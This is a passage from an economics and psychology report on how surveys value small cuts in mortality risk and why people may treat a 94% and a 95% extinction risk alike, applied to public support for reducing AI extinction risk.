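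In *Stated Preference* (2000), the Environmental Law Institute's proceedings of an EPA workshop, James Hammitt calculated how close to proportional payment should be to the size of the risk cut. His example is a person with an income of $40,000, a 28 in 10,000 chance of dying in the next year and a VSL of $5 million. That person would pay at most $500 to lower the risk by 1 in 10,000. Paying $500 would cut their income by 1.25%, so if VSL falls in proportion to income, it drops to no less than $4.94 million. The lower baseline risk reduces it by only another 0.01%. The person should therefore pay between $494 and $500 for a cut of 1 in 10,000 and, by the same reasoning, between $975 and $1,000 for a cut of 2 in 10,000. Doubling the cut should multiply the payment by at least 1.95.

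Most rival theories of how people choose under risk give a similar answer, as long as people react smoothly to small changes in probability, which they might not. Someone who treats a risk of 27 in 10,000 as zero would pay to cut the risk from 28 in 10,000 to 27, but nothing to cut it further. Hammitt considers this an ad hoc excuse. Someone could just as easily ignore a cut of 1 in 10,000 but care about a cut of 2 in 10,000, and their payments would then rise much faster than the size of the cut.

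### What Hammitt and Graham found

Hammitt and his Harvard colleague John Graham published the best-known test of this prediction in 1999. They looked for every survey since 1980 that had asked people to value a numerical cut in a health risk, and found 25. Only 14 showed how payments changed with the size of the cut, and eight of those dealt with the risk of death. In six of the eight, people offered significantly more for a larger cut, but in all eight the payments rose much less than proportionally. Surveys about non-fatal risks had the same problem.

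One of the eight was a 1985 British survey by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues, which asked about a coach trip abroad with an 8 in 100,000 risk of death. On average, respondents said they would pay £137 to lower that risk by 4 in 100,000 and £155 to lower it by 7 in 100,000. A 75% larger cut raised the payment by 13%, so the implied VSL fell from £3.4 million to £2.2 million. Respondents valued both cuts, so the difference should have been easy to notice, but 42% gave the same amount for each and 8% offered more for the smaller one.

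Hammitt and Graham also repeated a survey by Magnus Johannesson and colleagues that had produced plausible values. In the repeat, answers barely changed with the size of the risk cut. A plausible value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore weak evidence that respondents took the risk into account.

They then ran two telephone surveys of their own, each with about 1,000 Americans. In questions about airbags, doubling the cut in risk from 5 to 10 in 100,000 raised what people said they would pay by only 23%. Raising the cut from 10 to 15 in 100,000, for people who started at a higher risk, added 6% when it should have added nearly 50%. Almost a third of respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000. Alan Krupnick and colleagues describe these results in the Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health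 Issues* (1999). Their report gives the airbag cuts per 10,000, probably in error for per 100,000, since an American's total yearly risk of dying in a car crash was only about 2 in 10,000. The percentages are the same either way.

Answers about food poisoning varied even less with the size of the risk cut. Hammitt, Graham and Corso (1999), in *Valuation of Risks to Human Health Insensitivity to Magnitude*, report that payments did not differ at all between groups, even though one group's cut was ten times as large as another's. In an earlier report on the same project, Hammitt and Graham (1997) contrast this with repeated auctions for safer food, in which bids differed about twofold. They also compared probabilities to minutes in a year (a 20 in 100,000 risk is like 105 minutes), but this helped only modestly. Similar surveys in Taiwan had much the same result.

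The question worked better in reverse, when the researchers named a price for a car safety device and asked how large a cut in risk the respondent would need to buy it. People wanted a larger cut when the price was higher, and among those who felt confident in their answers, the cut rose roughly in proportion to the price. Less confident people's answers rose too little in some comparisons and too much in others.

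### Ladders and dots

If people struggle to grasp small probabilities, visual aids might help. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, posted visual aids to people across the United States, then telephoned them to ask about a side-impact airbag that would lower the yearly risk of dying in a crash to 1.5 in 10,000. Some respondents started from a risk of 2 in 10,000 and others from 2.5 in 10,000, so the airbag cut the risk by either 0.5 or 1 in 10,000.

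The researchers randomly gave people one of three visual aids or none. Two were risk ladders, one linear and one logarithmic, which marked familiar dangers such as dying in a fire. The third was a large sheet with 25,000 dots, on which a cut of 5 in 100,000 is about one dot and a cut of 10 in 100,000 is two or three.

| Visual aid | Median payment for a cut of 5 in 100,000 | Median payment for a cut of 10 in 100,000 | Ratio | VSL from the smaller and larger cut |
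|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $232 | $256 | 1.10 | $4.6 million, $2.6 million |
| Linear ladder | $279 | $383 | 1.37 | $5.6 million, $3.8 million |
| Logarithmic ladder | $207 | $342 | 1.65 | $4.1 million, $3.4 million |
| Dots | $159 | $306 | 1.93 | $3.2 million, $3.1 million |

Among people shown the dots, doubling the risk cut almost doubled the amount they would pay, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) was nearly the same for both cuts. Answers from people shown the logarithmic ladder were also statistically consistent with payment rising in proportion to the cut. Corso and colleagues conclude that surveys can produce valid prices if researchers explain the risk well enough.

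That conclusion rests on small groups, since each row of the table covers fewer than 300 people, divided between the two cuts. Given the standard errors, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.9 with the dots and from about 0.8 to 1.6 with no aid, so even the difference between those two groups is only borderline statistically significant. The two cuts also differ only by a factor of two, far less than the hundredfold difference between 1 in 10,000 and one percentage point.

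In *Age, Health and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions*, Cropper, Krupnick and colleagues (2002) asked 930 people aged 40 to 75 in Hamilton, Ontario, what they would pay for cuts of 1 and 5 in 10,000 in their yearly risk of death. Respondents used a computer that showed their chance of dying over ten years on a grid of 1,000 squares. They practised adding and erasing squares, then took a test of whether they understood. The amounts they said they would pay for the larger cut were still well below five times those for the smaller one.

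In *How Much Will People Pay for Longevity*, Krupnick (2001) reports that the survey's VSL ranged from C$1.2 million for the larger risk cut to C$3.8 million for the smaller one. Those figures imply that people would pay about C$380 a year for the smaller cut and C$600 for one five times as large. Health Canada was using a VSL of C$4.3 million, which is close to the survey's value for the smaller cut but more than three times its value for the larger one.

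More time to think may not solve the problem either. In the studies behind *On the contingent valuation of safety and the safety of contingent valuation*, people discussed the main ideas in focus groups before their interviews and could revise their answers after seeing them together. Their answers still varied little with the size of the safety improvement.

W. Kip Viscusi has suggested that respondents may understand the stated cut but not fully believe it. Suppose someone already thinks that airbags lower the risk by 6 in 100,000, and gives that belief as much weight as the researchers' figure. If the researchers say the cut is 5 in 100,000, the respondent will value a cut of 5.5. If they say it is 10 in 100,000, the respondent will value a cut of 8, and so will pay only 45% more for a stated cut that is twice as large. The payments are proportional to what the respondent believes, but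 a researcher who divides them by the stated figures will get the wrong VSL. This would probably be a bigger problem in a survey about AI, because people have seen airbags work but have never seen a programme prevent extinction. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking respondents how much they think the programme would lower the risk.

### What income limits can explain

Some flattening is reasonable, because a person who has already paid a lot has less money left, but how much depends on the share of income they are paying. Haninger and Hammitt (2010), in *Diminishing Willingness to Pay per Quality-Adjusted Life Year*, give the example of someone who pays 10% of their income for a safety improvement. If the value they put on safety falls in proportion to income, they still pay more than 90% as much per unit of risk as they would for a tiny improvement. Median payments in the airbag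 survey were mostly under 1% of a $40,000 income, so income limits could hardly have affected them.

The limits matter more for larger cuts. In this report's worked example, a person paying out of one year's consumption should pay 9.8 times as much for a cut of 1 in 10,000 as for a cut of 1 in 100,000, but only 4.2 times as much for a cut of one percentage point as for a cut of 1 in 1,000. If they can spread the payments over ten years, the 4.2 rises to 8.6.

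Someone paying from a single year's consumption should offer just 22% more for a two-point cut than for a one-point cut. If researchers found that pattern in a survey about extinction, they would need to look at the amounts offered, as well as the ratio, to tell whether people had run short of money or ignored the size of the cut. A person who offers two-thirds of a year's consumption for one point can't offer much more for two. The Europeans in the pandemic survey offered less than 1% of their income on average, so most could have paid far more for a larger cut.

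### One survey, many prices

Suppose people will pay $100 for a 1 in 10,000 cut in their risk of death and $120 for a cut of 10 in 10,000. The implied VSL falls from $1 million to $120,000. The table extends this pattern by assuming that payments rise by 20% each time the cut gets ten times larger. The last two columns show the price a researcher would calculate for a one-percentage-point cut by multiplying the VSL by 1%, as if the same VSL applied to a cut of any size.

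| Cut the survey asks about | Payment | Implied VSL | Price of one point per person | Price of one point for 340 million Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $69 | $69 million | $694,000 | $236 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $83 | $8.3 million | $83,000 | $28 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $1 million | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $120 | $120,000 | $1,200 | $410 billion |
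| 1 in 100 (one point) | $144 | $14,400 | $144 | $49 billion |

These payments are made up, but real surveys show the same tendency. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Environment, Health and Transport Policies* analysed surveys from many countries and found that people's incomes and the size of the risk cut in the question affected VSL most. Income should affect VSL, but the size of the cut should barely matter when the cut is small.

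Krupnick and colleagues noticed that researchers can help guarantee a "reasonable" VSL by choosing what size of risk cut to ask about. In the table, only the question about a cut of 1 in 100,000 gives a VSL close to the official American figures. If some researchers have chosen the size for this reason, even unconsciously, the agreement between surveys and wage studies described at the start of this report is less reassuring.

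The bottom row comes from a question about a one-point cut, so it needs no scaling up, but the price may still be wrong. Flat answers could mean people offer too much for small cuts, too little for large ones, or both. In the airbag survey, people who saw the dots offered about a third less for the smaller cut than people who saw nothing, and a fifth more for the larger one, which suggests that people may make both errors.

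Hammitt also worried that people might use flat answers to argue for splitting safety measures into small pieces. On the figures above, ten programmes that each cut the risk by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $1,000 per person if researchers asked about them separately, but a single programme that cut the risk by the same total would be worth $120.

### Birds and moral satisfaction

Economists first argued about scope, or how much answers rise with the size of the benefit, in surveys about nature. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages based on what people said they would pay to prevent such harm, so it hired researchers to test whether this method, called contingent valuation, worked.

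For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues questioned 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The shoppers read about migrating waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil, and said how much more their household would pay to cover the ponds with wire nets. Depending on the version of the survey, the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average payments were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three versions. The averages work out to 4 cents a bird for the smallest programme and less than a twentieth of a cent for the largest.

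The study has weaknesses. Exxon paid for it, although Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, says the company put no pressure on them. The researchers excluded 29% of the answers as protests, outliers or otherwise unusable. Critics such as the economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that the questionnaire also gave each number as a share of the bird population, and that even 200,000 was only about 2%, so all three numbers may have seemed small. Answers varied so much that the true average could have been as much as $37 higher for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, but that would still be a rise of less than half for a hundred times as many birds.

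Also in 1992, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling that comes from contributing to a worthy cause. Saving 2,000 birds may feel about as good as saving 200,000. In their surveys, people would pay nearly as much for part of a programme as for the whole of it. When they asked a separate group how satisfying it would be to contribute to various causes, the ratings predicted how much others would pay.

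Moral satisfaction can't easily explain the airbag results, because people who buy airbags are mainly protecting themselves and their passengers. But it could make answers to a survey about AI even less sensitive to the size of the risk cut than answers about cars. Preventing extinction protects the respondent and is also a very worthy cause, so people might misjudge the size of the cut and also pay for the satisfaction of supporting the cause.

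### What counts as passing

Richard Carson, an economist who has spent decades developing these surveys, argues that well-designed ones usually pass scope tests. In *Contingent Valuation* (2012), he defends the method as a practical alternative where there are no market prices. According to an OECD review of the method, the economist Jerry Hausman concluded that same year that respondents "invent their answers on the fly" and that no number was still better than one from contingent valuation.

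Part of this disagreement is about what a survey must show to pass a scope test. After the Alaskan spill, the US government asked a panel chaired by the Nobel prize-winning economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys were reliable enough to use. The panel said it would distrust a survey whose answers showed "inadequate responsiveness" to the scale of the damage. Many researchers took this to require a statistically significant rise in what people would pay for a larger benefit, but such a rise can be very small. In 2012, Desvousges and two co-authors examined what counts as adequate responsiveness, and Chapman, Bishop and colleagues published a critical reply, *On the adequacy of scope test results*, in 2016.

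Of the eight surveys on fatal risks that Hammitt and Graham reviewed, six pass if any significant rise in payment is enough, but none passes if payments must be nearly proportional to the cut in risk. At the workshop where Hammitt presented his test, Carson called proportionality nice but not essential. He said there was little evidence that people's behaviour in real markets met that standard either, and that it would be disturbing only if people paid no more at all for larger cuts.

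Carson's standard is a reasonable check of whether respondents noticed the difference between two programmes, but it is too weak for calculating a price per unit of risk. If payments rise by 20% when the cut rises tenfold, a large enough survey will pass Carson's test, yet the price per unit of risk will be about eight times higher for the smaller cut than for the larger one.

A government could avoid scaling by asking people about the exact programme it is considering. If most voters would accept a $500 tax to cut extinction risk by a tenth of a point, that is a good democratic reason to go ahead. But they might have accepted the same tax for a hundredth of a point, so their answer would not help the government decide how much more to spend on a programme that cut the risk by ten times as much.

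## Why 94% and 95% can seem the same

How people react to a cut in risk may also depend on how large the risk was to begin with. Cutting extinction risk from 95% to 94% prevents as many expected deaths as cutting it from 2% to 1%. But a voter could easily conclude from the first cut that everyone will die either way, and see the second as halving the danger.

Psychologists have described at least four habits of mind that could affect this reaction. People who show probability neglect respond to how bad an outcome is and give little weight to how likely it is. In probability weighting, people respond more to some changes in probability than to others of the same size. Proportional thinkers judge a cut in risk by the share of the risk it removes. Some people may also sort risks into a few categories, such as "safe" and "doomed", and see no point in a measure that leaves them in the "doomed"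 category.

The predictions for a one-point cut differ:

| Explanation | 95% to 94% | 51% to 50% | 2% to 1% | 1% to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability neglect | Almost no reaction | Almost no reaction | Almost no reaction | Very strong reaction |
| Probability weighting | Counts as 1.7 points | Counts as 0.6 points | Counts as 2.3 points | Counts as 4.0 points |
| Proportional thinking | Removes 1% of the danger | Removes 2% | Removes 50% | Removes 100% |
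| Categories and futility | No reaction, still "doomed" | Some reaction, if 50% counts as a coin toss | Little reaction, still "unlikely" | Strong reaction, now "safe" |

People may treat a 94% and a 95% chance of extinction alike. This is an inference from how they react to other dangers, since most of the evidence comes from studies of electric shocks, insurance, contaminated water and refugee camps.

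### When fear crowds out the odds

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when a danger stirs strong emotions, people picture the worst case and stop asking how likely it is. The main evidence is an experiment in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Some participants imagined that they had signed up for a study with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others imagined a chance of losing $20. Each person considered only one probability and said how much they would pay to avoid the risk.

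| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

The payments for the $20 loss are fairly sensible, although $1 is five times the expected loss at a 1% chance. For the shock, people would pay $7 to avoid the first point of risk and only $3 more to avoid the next 98, or about 3 cents each. If payments rose evenly between 1% and 99%, people would pay more than 200 times as much to go from 1% to zero as to go from 95% to 94%. The even rise is an assumption, because the experiment didn't include any probabilities in between.

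The only large replication tested a companion experiment from the same paper, about a pleasant outcome. Rottenstreich and Hsee had asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both prizes were certain, 35% chose the kiss, but when both had only a 1% chance, 70% did. This fitted the theory, because a small chance of something exciting seemed to keep more of its appeal than a small chance of money. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people. It found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records this as a failure and lists no other attempt to replicate the paper.

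The failure weakens the general theory but isn't a direct test of the shock result, and other experiments on unpleasant outcomes have had mixed results. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports a new version of the shock question, in which the amounts people would pay to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and a certain shock did not differ significantly. But when 37 volunteers chose between real shocks of different strengths, with chances from one in six up to certainty, they responded to probability about as much as people in earlier studies had responded when facing hypothetical losses of money. In *Money does not stink*, participants gambled with real bad smells and with the sums they would pay to avoid them, and they were less sensitive to probability with the smells. Emotion probably makes people pay less attention to probability in some settings,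 but there is little reason to trust the extreme figures from 2001 as a guide to how much less.

Sunstein also tested the idea on arsenic in drinking water, a risk that governments regulate. Law students in Chicago said what they would pay to remove the arsenic when it carried a cancer risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Some read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". Zeckhauser and Sunstein report a later round at Harvard.

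| Students | Average payment at 1 in 1,000,000 | Average payment at 1 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain description | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Chicago, gruesome description | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |
| Harvard, plain description | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard, gruesome description | $211 | $250 | 1.2 |

The gruesome description reduced the effect of the tenfold difference in risk at both universities. But the Harvard groups had 13 to 20 students each, and the Chicago difference was not statistically significant. Even with the plain description, payments rose much less than tenfold.

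People can show this kind of insensitivity without feeling strong emotion. Sunstein cites a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered to pay the same average premium for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of the risks, and a small probability means little to most people unless they have something to compare it with. Someone who reads that a scientist puts extinction risk at 94% also lacks a comparison. They can tell that 94% is bad, but have no reason to react differently than they would to 95%. Nearly everyone who saw both figures side by side would presumably prefer the lower one, but that doesn't tell us how much they would pay for it.

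Almost all of this research concerns overreaction to small risks. Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention the opposite mistake only in a footnote, where they say that people who neglect probability will respond too little to a cut in a high risk, thinking "I'm sure it's going to happen anyway". That is very close to the claim that 94% and 95% can seem the same, but they offer no experiment to support it.

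Two risks can also feel the same to someone who still chooses sensibly between them. Sunstein describes a study in which people named the most they would pay for various risky investments. The amounts they named depended on the chance of a loss, but their reported worry barely did. In other experiments, people waiting for a shock became more physically aroused if they expected a stronger one, but not if they thought a shock was more likely. A voter could be equally frightened by 94% and 95% and still vote for the policy that lowers the risk to 94%.

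### How prospect theory bends probabilities

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for how much weight people put on an outcome with probability p:

w(p) = p^g ÷ [p^g + (1 − p)^g]^(1/g).

The constant g describes how much people distort probabilities. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. If g is somewhat below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated g at 0.69 for losses.

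For a 95% risk, 0.95 to the power 0.69 is 0.965, and 0.05 to the same power is 0.127. These add up to 1.092, which becomes 1.136 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.965 by 1.136 gives a weight of 85.0%. The same steps give 83.3% for a 94% risk, so a one-point cut in the risk lowers its weight by 1.7 points.

| Cut in risk | Weight before | Weight after | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
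| 100% to 99% | 100% | 94.5% | 5.5 points |
| 95% to 94% | 85.0% | 83.3% | 1.7 points |
| 51% to 50% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 0.6 points |
| 2% to 1% | 6.2% | 4.0% | 2.3 points |
| 1% to 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 4.0 points |

(The changes come from unrounded weights.) Under probability weighting, people should react almost three times as strongly to a cut from 95% to 94% as to one from 51% to 50%, and about three-quarters as strongly as to one from 2% to 1%. The theory therefore can't explain why people would treat 94% and 95% alike.

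The formula does explain the usual answer to the Russian roulette puzzle described earlier. Taking the only bullet out of a six-chamber revolver lowers the weight by 23 points, while going from four bullets to three lowers it by only 11. The formula also fits what psychologists call the certainty effect. Sunstein notes that people are far keener to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%. Under the formula, the first cut lowers the weight by 4.0 points and the second by 1.6.

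Reducing the chance of disaster from 100% to 99% should have the largest effect in the table, because it gives people some hope where they had none. If so, a person who believes that advanced AI will definitely kill everyone might react much more strongly to evidence of a 1% chance of survival than to evidence that raised that chance from 5% to 6%.

All these numbers come from a smooth curve fitted to a limited set of answers. Tversky and Kahneman's participants were 25 graduate students who considered gambles with imaginary money. The probabilities included 90%, 95% and 99%, but not 94%, so the 1.7 points for a cut from 95% to 94% depend on the curve's shape between the tested values. If people treated everything above 90% as one category, a smooth curve would not show it. Kahneman and Tversky warned in their 1979 paper that people may either neglect or exaggerate the difference between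 a high probability and certainty.

People also differ in how much they distort probabilities. In the experiment with real shocks, the median value of g was 0.685, almost the same as Tversky and Kahneman's, but undistorted probabilities better fit the choices of five of the 37 volunteers. For people like them, every cut in the table counts as exactly one point.

### Judging a cut by its share of the danger

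Proportional thinking gives people a more direct reason to dismiss a cut from 95% to 94%, which removes only about 1% of the risk. People who judged cuts purely by proportion would value a fall from 95% to 47.5% the same as a fall from 2% to 1%, because both halve the risk. Yet the first would prevent 3.9 billion expected deaths, 47.5 times as many as the second.

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found this habit in judgements about saving lives. In two of their studies, people thought a programme that would save a fixed number of lives was more beneficial when fewer people were at risk. In one question, people were less willing to send aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp in Rwanda if the camp was larger.

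The third study asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Someone who considered only the number of lives saved would have said 9,000 both times, while someone who considered only the share saved would have said 60% both times, or 174,000 lives in the larger group. The typical answer fell between the two, but people still wanted 11 times as many lives saved for the same money when the larger group was at risk.

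The psychologist Jonathan Baron found a similar effect with insurance in 1997. People were less willing to pay for a government scheme to treat a disease if it left more patients uncured, even though it cured the same number. Baron thought people were confusing relative and absolute risk.

A share may appeal to people because it is easier to judge than a number. In another experiment by Paul Slovic and others, people gave stronger support to airport safety equipment that would save 98% of 150 lives than to equipment that would save 150 lives. Most of us don't know whether 150 is a lot of lives for such equipment to save, but 98% is obviously close to the maximum. Removing 1% of a danger likewise sounds like failure, even when the danger is so large that 1% of it is 83 million lives.

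*Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) connects these findings with a different part of prospect theory, the curve for how people value gains and losses. The curve flattens as the amounts grow, so one death seems to matter less when it is one of many. Whether this makes a cut from 95% to 94% seem small depends on where people start counting. If they start from a world in which nobody dies, the cut reduces the expected loss from 7.9 billion deaths to 7.8 billion, where the curve is nearly flat. If they start from the present 95% risk, they gain 83 million lives, which should feel as good as the same gain from any other baseline.

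The wording of a message could change that starting point. A cut in extinction risk from 95% to 94% raises the chance of survival by a fifth, while a cut from 2% to 1% raises it by about 1%. Someone who thinks in proportions should prefer the cut from 2% to 1% when the message describes the chance of extinction, but the cut from 95% to 94% when it describes the chance of survival. Campaigners who expect disaster might get a better response by talking about survival, although the studies above didn't test that.

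### Doomed, safe and pointless

People may also ignore the exact percentage once they decide what kind of situation they are in. Sunstein argues they tend to see themselves as either "safe" or "unsafe", when the useful question is how likely the harm is. He cites an insurance experiment in which people split into two groups. Below some level of risk they treated the danger as zero and offered little or nothing for cover, and above it they offered much more than the expected loss. In another study, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they wouldn't wear a seatbelt. Over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, that chance adds up to about 1%.

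These studies are about the line between "safe" and "unsafe". People may plausibly have a similar line at the other end of the scale, above which they consider themselves doomed, but Sunstein doesn't test this. If they do, a cut from 95% to 94% will mean nothing to someone whose line is at 80%, and a great deal to someone whose line falls between the two numbers. The average reaction across a large group could then rise smoothly with the risk even if each person reacted only at their own line. Researchers would need several answers from each person to detect this.

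The Americans mentioned earlier who would make preventing extinction the highest priority only if the risk reached around 30% may also have had a threshold in mind. For someone who applied that rule, preventing extinction would stay the highest priority after a cut from 95% to 94%, and would stay a lower one after a cut from 2% to 1%.

A cut in risk can feel futile because of the risk that remains. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reviews evidence that people become less willing to help a given number of victims as the total number in need, including those nobody can help, grows. Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and Marcus Mayorga studied one reason for this in 2015. In their experiments, people felt less good about helping a child when they were also thinking about other children they couldn't help. The researchers called this "pseudoinefficacy" because the help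 was just as effective but seemed less so.

A 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic found a similar effect in donations. People who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38 of the $5 they had earned. Those who also read statistics about millions of other hungry Africans gave $1.43, or 40% less. The statistics may have made the gift seem too small to matter, or they may just have made people more calculating, so this is only indirect evidence that a sense of futility reduces giving.

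The comparison with extinction is misleading in one important way. When an aid worker saves 1,000 people in a camp of 100,000, the other 99,000 still need help, and it is natural to feel sad about them. A one-point cut in extinction risk saves everyone in one future out of a hundred and makes no difference in the rest. The remaining 94% is the chance that humanity still goes extinct, rather than a share of people left without help.

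Someone who understands this may still hate spending money on something that will probably fail. But a cut from 2% to 1% will also make no difference in 99 futures out of 100. In 98 of them everyone would have survived anyway, and in one everyone dies regardless. People may find it easier to accept wasting money on a danger that never arrived than on one that killed them. Both cuts fail to make a difference equally often, so if this preference affects people's choices, they are responding to how the failure would feel rather than how likely it is.

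Proportional thinking and futility both predict a weak response to a cut from 95% to 94%, but a larger cut could distinguish them. A cut from 95% to 47.5% halves the risk, as does a cut from 2% to 1%, so proportional thinkers should value the two equally. Someone put off by the remaining danger should value the cut to 47.5% less, because it still leaves an almost even chance that everyone dies.

### Reactions to warnings about AI

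The evidence on AI itself is mostly about whether people respond to the subject of extinction, with little on how they respond to particular probabilities. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

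Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives, but acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

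This method only ranks messages against each other, so the theme in last place might still persuade many people. A respondent could also reject an extinction message because they didn't believe it, were frightened by it or couldn't see what to do about it. The test compared themes rather than probabilities, so it can't show whether a 10% risk would persuade people less than a 90% risk.

If messages about extinction provoke little emotion, strong emotion can't explain why people ignore the odds. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, suggests that even high estimates provoke little feeling because the danger seems abstract, while the AI people use every day seems helpful. He thinks a serious accident, such as a long power cut caused by AI, could change that. On Sunstein's theory, such an accident would make people more willing to pay for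 safety, but they would also care less whether the risk was 5% or 50%.

Anger could have the same effect as fear. Sunstein describes experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements, with radiation from nuclear waste, which people could blame on someone. People felt much more threatened by the waste, even when the risk was identical. They also responded to a 1 in 100,000 risk from waste just as they did to a 1 in a million risk. AI companies are easy to blame too, so public anger at them could increase support for safety rules without making voters care how much risk each rule removes.

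Surveys can also miss small differences in what people believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before and after the event, 89 audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the top two were "80–95%" ("very likely") and "Above 95%" ("near certain").

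Someone whose estimate fell from 95% to 94% would have ticked the same box both times, as would someone who went from 94% to 81%, from 51% to 50%, or from 2% to 1%. But a fall from 96% to 95% would have moved someone down a box, and it would have counted as a fall of ten points because Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range in their calculations. They point out that moving one box can mean a change of 5 points near the ends of the scale or 20 in the middle.

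Wide ranges make sense for a quick poll of an audience, most of whom have probably never tried to distinguish 94% from 95%. Whether anyone's estimate is precise enough to support that distinction is a separate question. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of people ticked the same box before and after the talk. The survey shows that a talk can change what some people believe about the risk, at least in an audience that chose to attend, but not how they would respond to a safety measure that lowered the risk by a point.

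A better experiment would tell people the risk of extinction with and without a programme. Researchers could randomly assign each respondent a programme that cuts the risk from 95% to 94%, from 51% to 50%, from 2% to 1% or from 1% to zero, and ask whether they would accept a tax to fund it, with the tax the same for every programme. Half the respondents would see the programme described by the chance of survival instead. If the cut from 51% to 50% got the least support, that would support probability weighting, the only one of the four explanations that clearly predicts this result. If support for the cut from 95% to 94% rose sharply when people read that survival would go from 5% to 6%, proportional thinking would be the more likely cause, and changing the wording might be enough to correct it.

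## Choosing safety work when each cut is small and hard to measure

People can also reasonably discount a fall from 95% to 94% because nobody can measure it. Researchers would have to observe the outcomes of about 4,000 separate worlds to tell those two risks apart with the confidence scientists usually want. Telling 2% from 1% would take about 1,300, so people who think extinction is unlikely face the same problem. Epidemiologists can detect a 1 in 100,000 change in the risk of dying in a car crash because they can count deaths among millions of drivers. Extinction researchers have only one world to observe, and every published figure is somebody's judgement.

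### How unstable the estimates are

A 2023 survey put several versions of the extinction question to 2,778 AI researchers. Kestin and Soares report the answers to one version, which asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, about 11 points higher, because some researchers gave far higher figures. Another version asked only about such disasters caused by humans failing to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, double the median for the broader question, even though these disasters can't be more likely than AI disasters of every kind.

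The public's answers are even less stable. When the organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked ordinary people for odds instead of percentages, and gave them examples of rare events, the median answer fell from a few percent to less than one in a million.

The tournament that produced the earlier medians of 0.38% and 3% was meant to bring people's views closer together, but superforecasters and specialists still disagreed after reading the same background material and debating it. In 2023 the organisers tried again with 11 people who doubted the danger and 11 who feared it. After weeks of discussion, the doubters' median was still about 0.1% and the other group's about 20%. Researchers may disagree partly because some are unfamiliar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled machine learning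 experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

Newer figures haven't settled much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave AI models the 2023 survey's question word for word, but the models learned from what people have written, so their answer is hardly independent evidence. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. Her column also shows how easily they change in retelling, because it replaces "within the next decade" with "by 2030", which more than doubles the implied risk per year. Other warnings contain no number. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human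 feedback, spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

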